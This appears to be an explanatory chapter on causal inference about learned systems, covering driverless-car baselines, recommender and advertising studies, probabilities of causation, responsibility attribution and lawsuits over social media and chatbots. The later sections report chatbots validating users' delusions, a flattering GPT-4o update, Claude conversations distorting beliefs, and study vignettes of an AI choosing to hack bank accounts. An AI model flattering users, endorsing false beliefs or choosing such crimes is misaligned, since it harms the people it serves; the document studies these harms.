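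The study shows how a chatbot responds to a message, not how a person does. Lost sleep or a friend's phone call can't affect the simulated user. It was also instructed to provoke unsafe replies and keep going, whereas a real person might close the app. Clinicians who read samples of the conversations judged 80 percent of the exchanges genuine-sounding or broadly plausible. But text can sound realistic even if the model wrongly predicts how someone with depression would react to a safer reply, and the study did not measure anyone's health. Its results are most useful for choosing which messages to test in a trial with real people.

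### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The natural baseline for a driverless car is a human driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

The human crash rate used for comparison has to come from similar places and roads. Suppose that human drivers in one region have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and do half of their driving on each. Their overall rate is 2.5. A driverless fleet that does 90 percent of its driving on city streets has a rate of 2, which appears to be 20 percent lower. But human drivers with the same mix of roads would have a rate of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so the fleet's rate is 46 percent lower on a like-for-like comparison. If the fleet drove mainly on freeways, ignoring the type of road would make it look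 safer relative to human drivers than it is. Location needs the same adjustment, because a quiet suburb and a crowded city centre have different crash rates even on similar streets. The mix can also change quickly, for example when a company starts to offer freeway rides.

Even after adjusting for place and road type, self-driving cars and human drivers differ in other ways that affect their crash rates. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so part of the gap in crash rates may come from the vehicle and its upkeep instead of the learned policy. Both crash totals also include some crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. People often don't report minor collisions, which is a problem for any such comparison, but injury crashes are harder to leave unreported.

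A simple sensitivity analysis shows how large an error these problems would have to cause to explain a fleet's whole advantage. Suppose a driverless fleet had 20 injury crashes for every 100 in the human benchmark. The benchmark would have to be five times the correct figure for the fleet to have no real advantage. Moderate errors in the adjustments could change the estimated 80 percent reduction, but not the conclusion that the fleet had fewer injury crashes. The comparison still does not measure the effect of introducing robotaxis to a city, which also depends on whether passengers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home.

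### Amazon clicks that would have happened anyway

Researchers can check a non-experimental method by using it where a trial has measured the same effect or a similar one. An early check concerned product recommendations on Amazon. About 30 percent of visits to product pages came from clicks on recommendations, but many of those shoppers would have found the recommended product anyway. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have been planning to search for a hat.

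Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used sudden jumps in a product's traffic to separate the clicks a recommendation causes from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits, 12 of which lead to a click on the recommended hat. One day the gloves appear on television and the page gets 1,000 extra visits. The number of people who go directly to the hat's page does not change, so the programme has not made hats more popular. If clicks from the gloves to the hat rise by 30, the recommendation led 30/1,000, or 3 percent, of the extra visitors to the hat. At that rate, the recommendation causes 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other 9 would have happened without it.

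The data came from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing history, and contained more than 4,000 products with a suitable jump. Sharma and colleagues estimated that recommendations caused about a quarter of the clicks they received, so counting every click would overstate their effect about fourfold. They consider a quarter to be an upper limit, partly because shoppers would search harder if the whole site had no recommendations.

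The estimate could also be too low. People who arrive because of a television programme may care only about that product and so be less open to suggestions than ordinary shoppers. Requiring steady traffic to the recommended product also tends to select less interesting products. The authors found no sign that visitors during the jumps were less interested in the products than usual, but they warn against applying the result to all of Amazon.

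If recommendations cause a quarter of the 30 percent of visits that come through them, they cause roughly 8 percent of all visits. In a trial on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users, recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but the trial tested a different site and recommender, so the match could be chance.

### Facebook advertising estimates and 663 trials

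Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, ran a much stricter check by comparing trial results with non-experimental estimates for the same advertising campaigns. They used 663 large Facebook trials in which randomly chosen people could not see the campaign's ads. The median trial had about 7.3 million users.

The researchers left out the control group to imitate an advertiser that had not run a trial. Among the people eligible for the ads, 77 percent saw at least one, and the researchers compared them with those who saw none. They adjusted for more than 5,000 user characteristics, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of who would respond. One method, matching, compared people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, combined a model of that chance with a model of the outcome, much like the doubly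 robust estimators described earlier.

The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised the number of people who took an action. The last column gives the median distance between the trial's result and the double machine learning estimate for the same campaign.

| Outcome | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
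| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The estimates of the ads' effect were usually too high. If 100 people would have bought a product without the ads, the median trial result implies that 105 bought it with them, while the median double machine learning estimate implies 124. The method's errors were larger than the gap between the medians because they varied widely between campaigns, and some estimates were far too low. An advertiser therefore can't correct an estimate by subtracting a standard amount.

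Both methods came closer to the trial than an unadjusted comparison in about four-fifths of cases. They also did better when ads went to new customers than when they went to people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were still large. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs a separate auction each time an ad slot becomes available, and platforms typically do not keep all the information used in each auction. So even 5,000 variables left out some of the reasons one person saw an ad and another did not.

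This contrasts with the test on Bing, where estimates of what would happen with more ads closely matched the results on live traffic. The company had added random variation and recorded its probabilities, which was more useful for judging a learned policy's effect than thousands of facts about each user.

### What personalised recommendations add at Netflix

Netflix's recommender makes some choices at random in order to learn. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used this variation to estimate how much people would watch under other recommenders. All of the authors were working for Netflix. In their model, the appeal of title j to user i is

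tastes of user i · traits of title j + bonus if recommended + chance

The model learns tastes and traits from viewing histories. It assumes that each day users pick the title that appeals to them most, or watch nothing if no title appeals enough. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by two million Americans, then replaced the recommendations in the model and recalculated what people would watch.

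The share of days on which people watched something fell by 4 percent with matrix factorisation, the kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier. It fell by 12 percent when everyone received the most popular titles, and by 16 percent with random titles.

People who receive a Netflix recommendation are much more likely to watch the title than an average user who does not. In the model, 51 percent of that gap arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who already tend to like them, and the recommendation itself causes the other 49 percent. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore overstate the effect of recommendations by about a factor of two.

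To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a five-week trial with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films, and fewer of other kinds. When a title became less visible, the researchers measured how much of the viewing it lost went to each other title and how much went to none. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the trial's results and explained 73 percent of their variation.

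That is a much better match than in the Facebook study, but the trial tested only small changes, similar to those in the company's routine experiments, and not the replacement of Netflix's whole recommender. The model assumes, for example, that people would give random recommendations as much weight as they give the current ones. People would probably learn to ignore them, so the authors think the true losses would be larger.

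*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that allows a partial comparison. Some of the 8.5 million subscribers in the trial kept an older version of the recommender for 60 days while the others received each update. The updates raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 percent, which the paper notes is about 5 percent of the model's estimate for the whole change since matrix factorisation.

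If the 4 percent had built up evenly over ten years, two months would account for only about 0.07 percent, a third of what the trial found. The gap may exist because progress was unusually fast in early 2025, because gains from separate updates partly replace each other over time, or because the model's estimate of the current system's value is too low. Giving a random group of subscribers the old algorithm would measure the 4 percent directly.

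## Individual cases: reports, courts and the probability of causation

A trial can show that a policy harms people on average, but someone who fell ill while using it wants to know whether it made them ill. Nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the policy, so an analyst can at most estimate the probability that they would have stayed well.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. For someone who had the policy and came to harm, it is

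PN = P(no harm without the policy | had the policy and came to harm)

As with any effect, "without the policy" has to refer to a definite baseline.

Suppose a large trial of the evening app finds that 30 in every 1,000 people with the app have a serious depressive episode within a year, compared with 20 in every 1,000 people without it. The trial does not show how many people would have an episode whether or not they had the app. All three columns of this table fit this result.

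| People in every 1,000 | App never prevents an episode | App prevents 5 | App prevents 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode with or without the app | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Episode only with the app | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Episode only without the app | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of app users' episodes that the app caused | 33% | 50% | 100% |

At least a third of the app users who had an episode would therefore not have had one without the app. The share is exactly a third only if the app never prevents an episode in anyone. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". It is an odd assumption for an app built to prevent low mood, though it may be reasonable for a poison. The more people the app protected, the more episodes it must have caused in others to produce the same totals.

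When there is no confounding and the harm is rare, the general result is

[P(harm | policy) − P(harm | no policy)] / P(harm | policy) ≤ PN ≤ 1

with a lower limit of zero if the policy reduces harm on average. A larger trial would make the two percentages more precise, but it would not narrow the gap between one third and one.

The probability of necessity applies only to people who have already come to harm. Someone deciding whether to install the app needs what Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the app would harm a person who is well without it. In this trial, that chance is between 1 and 3.1 percent. An app can cause most of the episodes among its users while posing only a small risk to each new user.

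### Doubled risk

The lower limit can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the policy divided by the risk without it. In the example, RR is 1.5 and the limit is one third. When RR is 2, the limit is one half. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, because the usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more probable than not".

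They consider this a conservative reading of the standard. Without confounding, a relative risk (RR) above 2 guarantees that causation is more likely than not, but an RR below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely. In the middle column of the table, for example, the RR is only 1.5, yet the app caused half of the episodes. Tian and Pearl credit Robins and Greenland, among others, with the point that the probability of causation depends on how causes combine in individuals, even without confounding. Robins and Greenland's 1989 paper gave this probability a mathematical model, according to *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (2018).

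The rule can also miss harm from earlier onset. Suppose the app brings on episodes two years early in people who would have had them anyway. A study that counts everyone who ever has an episode would find a relative risk of 1, even though each of these people lost two healthy years because of the app.

The relative risk is also an average over a group, and the person in question may belong to a subgroup where it differs. Suppose half of the people in the trial had been depressed before. Among them, 5 percent have an episode with the app and 2 percent without it. Among the rest, the figures are 1 and 2 percent. The overall rates are still 3 and 2 percent, but for a user with a history of depression the probability of necessity is now at least 60 percent. The lower limit for all harmed users also rises, from a third to a half, because the app caused at least 15 of the 30 episodes. Kuroki (2012),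 in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower limits from recorded characteristics, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of what causes what. A plaintiff and a defendant could each look for the grouping that suits them, so it matters whether someone chose the groups before seeing the results.

### Adding records of people who chose for themselves

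People in a trial use a product because researchers assigned it to them, while people who bring lawsuits usually chose it. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show that this difference can be informative. Mr A died after taking a painkiller, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, as did 14 of every 1,000 assigned to go without it. The trial alone gives a lower limit of (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5 percent, for the probability that the drug caused Mr A's death.

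The family also has records of patients who made their own choice. Half took the drug, and 2 in every 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who did not take it. Among 2,000 such patients, 1,000 took the drug and 1,000 did not. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug. The 1,000 who did not take it account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among its users, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. The records appear to favor the manufacturer because terminally ill patients happened to avoid the drug.

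Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they made up the numbers, and the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in them. If the true death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower limit would drop from 100 percent to 50 percent. The argument also requires the trial and the records to describe the same population. For a social media feed or a chatbot, this would mean combining a trial that represents all potential users with records of who chose to use the product and what happened to them. The trials of feeds and chatbots described earlier mostly measured average changes in attitudes or loneliness, and they were too small to estimate the rate of a rare harm.

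### Several decision makers

Tian and Pearl warn that their probabilities of causation are too crude for outcomes that develop in stages. An illness may follow a long series of decisions by an app, a doctor, a parent and the patient, each made in response to earlier ones.

Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example where the test goes wrong. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. If he hadn't, he would have used the second chance and the victim would still have died, so the first poisoning fails the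 but-for test even though it caused the death.

An extension by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl lets the analyst hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. The assassin did nothing at his second chance. If that is held fixed, the victim would have lived without the first poisoning, so the first poisoning was a cause of the death.

But this remedy fails in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. Yet if the bodyguard had picked the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Similarly, a parent might block one channel of harmful videos,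 and a recommender might then find the same material elsewhere. Holding the recommendations fixed would make the parent's choice of channel a cause of what the child saw, although the recommender would have found the material whichever channel the parent blocked.

To solve this problem, Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions that would all have to change for the outcome to change. An action in that set is part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when taking it. The other actions in the set are background conditions. Under this definition, the first poisoning is a cause but the bodyguard's choice is not.

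Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how responsibility is measured. An older measure, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions that would have to change to change the outcome. An assassin with no second plan scores 1, while one who would have tried again scores a half, because two of his actions would have to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own background actions, such as a second attempt, out of the count, so both assassins score 1. Under the older measure, a company would look less responsible for its recommender showing a harmful video today if the recommender would otherwise have shown it tomorrow. In simulated card games, correcting for the problems they identify changed the players' scores by a total of up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the scoring method.

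### An AI adviser and a clinician

Attribution is also difficult when one agent's action may matter mainly because of how another responds. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that recommends a treatment for sepsis, which a clinician can override. The clinician accepts the recommendation and the patient gets worse. A different recommendation might have led to recovery only because the clinician would have rejected it and chosen something better. In that case, it would be misleading to conclude that the AI should have recommended the other treatment.

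*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of one decision between its influence on the environment and its influence on later decisions. In the paper's simulated case, a clinician follows an AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success. Of that effect, 54.4 percent comes through the patient's condition and 45.6 percent through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards.

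They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the second part between the two. Suppose an effect would be 10 points if only the AI's later actions changed, 4 if only the clinician's did, and 20 if both did. The AI adds 10 points if we count it first and 16 if second, so its share is the average, 13. The clinician adds 4 or 10, for a share of 7. The shares add up to 20, whereas the two separate effects add up to 14. In the simulations, adding up the separate effects missed the total by up to 95 percent.

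Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the result to assign blame. A clinician may be expected to foresee how a drug will affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will react. In the simulated case, the clinician would then bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision at step 10. The remaining 26.5 percent comes through the AI's later recommendations, and the calculation does not determine who should be held responsible for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should act if they know in advance how responsibility will be divided.

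These percentages look more exact than the "at least a third" from the trial, but they depend on a similar assumption. Data alone cannot show what would have happened in one case, so the researchers assume a property called noise monotonicity. The 2023 paper notes that when every variable has only two values, this property implies the "no prevention" assumption above. The 2024 paper acknowledges that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggests calculating ranges instead. It is also much easier to replay a simulated patient than a real one.

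### Reports of harm from chatbots

Most claims that an AI system harmed a particular person begin with an account by that person or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 such accounts, 95 by the people affected and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the accounts mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, a sixth mentioned the loss of a job, and four described a death by suicide.

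Every account in this collection involves both a chatbot and a harm, because people filled in the form to report the two together. The collection leaves out people who used a chatbot and stayed well, and people who became ill without using one, so it can't be used to estimate either of the two rates needed to calculate the probability of necessity. Coincidence alone would produce many such accounts. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of chatbot use, that would include 90,000 of those users.

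The order of events is also hard to establish from memory. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, develop grand ideas and talk to a chatbot all night. In that case, the heavy use would be an early symptom, though the chatbot might still make the episode worse. Over half of the people who wrote about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Relatives and friends filled in a form with a question about how the person had changed "after connecting with the AI", wording that encourages them to date the change from that point. The form also included a direct question about isolation, and isolation was 54 percentage points more common in accounts by others than in first-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute episode may not recognise some of their own symptoms, and that others may write mainly about the most severe cases.

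The timing of the reported harms is only weak evidence that changes to ChatGPT contributed to them. Among the 86 accounts that gave a month, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. But chatbot use was growing throughout this period, as Morrin and colleagues point out, and a form that opened in August probably attracted people whose troubles were recent.

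They describe the accounts as a preliminary signal, not as evidence of causality or of how common such harms are. That is a fair description, but the accounts are still useful because they show which harms researchers should measure and which chatbot behaviours they should test, such as agreeing with a delusion. Drug regulators use side-effect reports in much the same way, to decide what to study next.

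### Signs of harm inside conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started from conversations instead of complaints. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They classified the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, usually because the chatbot had endorsed something the user already believed.

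For conversations with moderate or severe potential, they also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, or sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, or roughly 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million.

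Unlike the 185 accounts, these figures have a denominator. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, since someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to mention it. That is a good reason to treat the figures as a minimum for how often such distortions occur, but not for how often the chatbot caused them. A user convinced that relatives were spying on him might have confronted them anyway, and a user who regrets a message the chatbot drafted might have written a worse one alone.

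Regret at least shows that the user disliked the result and connected it with the advice. But users may view such conversations favorably at the time. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The study also covers single conversations, so it does not track a person's health a month later. To estimate how much harm chatbots cause, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users over time, including those who never complain. Morrin and colleagues call for this kind of forward-looking monitoring.

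### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts cannot wait for such studies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman called KGM in court papers. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said they had addicted her and contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. The jury found that the companies had designed and run their products negligently and had failed to warn users, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

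Kaley's lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They did not have to prove that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. Jurors applying this test do not have to estimate a probability or a relative risk.

The companies blamed her family history, trouble at home and at school, and learning disabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* (2026) adds the effects of the pandemic. The companies also argued that she had turned to the platforms to cope with problems she already had. Meta stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

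A troubled home is an obvious possible confounder, but the platforms may still have caused the illness. Suppose that in difficult homes, 40 of every 100 heavy users become depressed and 25 of every 100 other teenagers do, while in calm homes the figures are 12 and 10. Suppose also that heavy users do not otherwise differ from the rest. The home is then the larger risk, but among heavy users, heavy use accounts for at least 15 of the 40 cases in difficult homes and 2 of the 12 in calm ones. A difficult home can therefore make a platform more harmful to the child who lives there. The argument about coping is an objection to the second supposition. If the unhappiest children in difficult homes use social media the most, part of the difference between 40 and 25 comes from their unhappiness.

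The court also told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury had to consider only design, and her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The causal baseline was something like the same platforms with the same posts but without the negligently designed features. That baseline is hard to imagine, because the effect of a feature depends on the content it delivers. Autoplay that leads from one cartoon to the next has a different effect from autoplay that leads to videos about dieting.

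The instruction also limits what we can infer from the verdict about learned policies. A ranking algorithm affects people largely by choosing which posts they see, and an endless feed can run in chronological order without a learned policy. The jury found that the design of two products harmed one person, but it did not separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of the other features.

Jurors assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. These shares divide responsibility between the defendants and do not measure how much of Kaley's illness each one caused, since they add up to 100 although nobody claimed that the two companies were the only influences on her. Causal contributions need not add up to 100 percent. Both platforms were necessary if removing either one would have kept her well, and neither was necessary if each alone would have been enough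 to make her ill.

The jurors were not unanimous, and at one point told the judge they were struggling to agree about one defendant. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. In July Meta filed a notice of appeal and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

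### Settlements and suits over chatbots

Kaley's case was a test case, meant to guide thousands of similar claims, but the next test cases in Los Angeles produced no verdicts. One due for trial in August ended when three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. A second trial, on behalf of two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B., reached jury selection. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled by the end of October, leaving only Snap, the owner of Snapchat. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap settled on November 2, two days before opening statements. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* adds that in August Meta had agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to settle with nearly every US state and territory.

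A settlement is not a finding about causation, because companies also settle to avoid legal costs and to keep their executives and internal documents out of court. Counting verdicts can't show how often social media harms teenagers either, because settlements and dropped claims affect which cases reach a verdict. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose, the remaining verdicts will make their products look safer than they are. If plaintiffs drop their weaker claims, the remaining verdicts will make the products look more harmful than they are.

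Lawsuits over chatbots raise the same questions about a single, continuous conversation. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two that were before US courts when they wrote. The families of two teenagers who died by suicide blame Character.AI in one case and ChatGPT in the other. Both teenagers had formed intense attachments to the chatbots and told them about suicidal thoughts. Section 230 concerns what other people post, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so a company may find it harder to separate design from content in its defence. A stored conversation is also a fuller record than most cases of harm leave. Engineers could replay it, as in the audit of nine chatbots, but a court would still have to judge what would have changed for the teenager if the chatbot had replied differently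 or a parent had known about the conversations.

### How lay people assign causation

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so Carro and Lagnado tested how ordinary people judge cases that involve AI. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about a theft in which a user and an AI system both played a part. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far each had caused the losses. The table shows average ratings from two of the experiments.

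| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the AI to hack bank accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders a human to hack bank accounts, and they do | 56 for the AI's order | 84 for the human's hacking |
| AI asks a human to make money, and they choose hacking | 27 for the AI's request | 93 for the human's hacking |

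In the last two rows the roles are reversed, so the first figure is for the AI that gave the instruction and the second is for the human who carried it out.

When one party chose the crime and the other had only asked for money, participants saw the one who chose it as the main cause, whether human or machine. When both had knowingly taken part, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even if the human had only given the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI under orders has little freedom to refuse.

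These judgements do not follow the but-for test. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. In the first row of the table, they thought the losses about equally unlikely without the human (24) and without the AI (22), yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. People seem to consider intention and control as well as what would have happened otherwise.

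Causal ratings also depend on how the system is described. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although participants could have given everyone a high score. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. A lawyer might therefore reduce one party's apparent role just by describing more of the others involved.

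The experiments used short stories about theft, and participants did not deliberate together or hear evidence from two sides. The stories also stated what each party did and that the hacking led to the losses. In Kaley's trial, the main dispute was whether the platforms had led to the harm.
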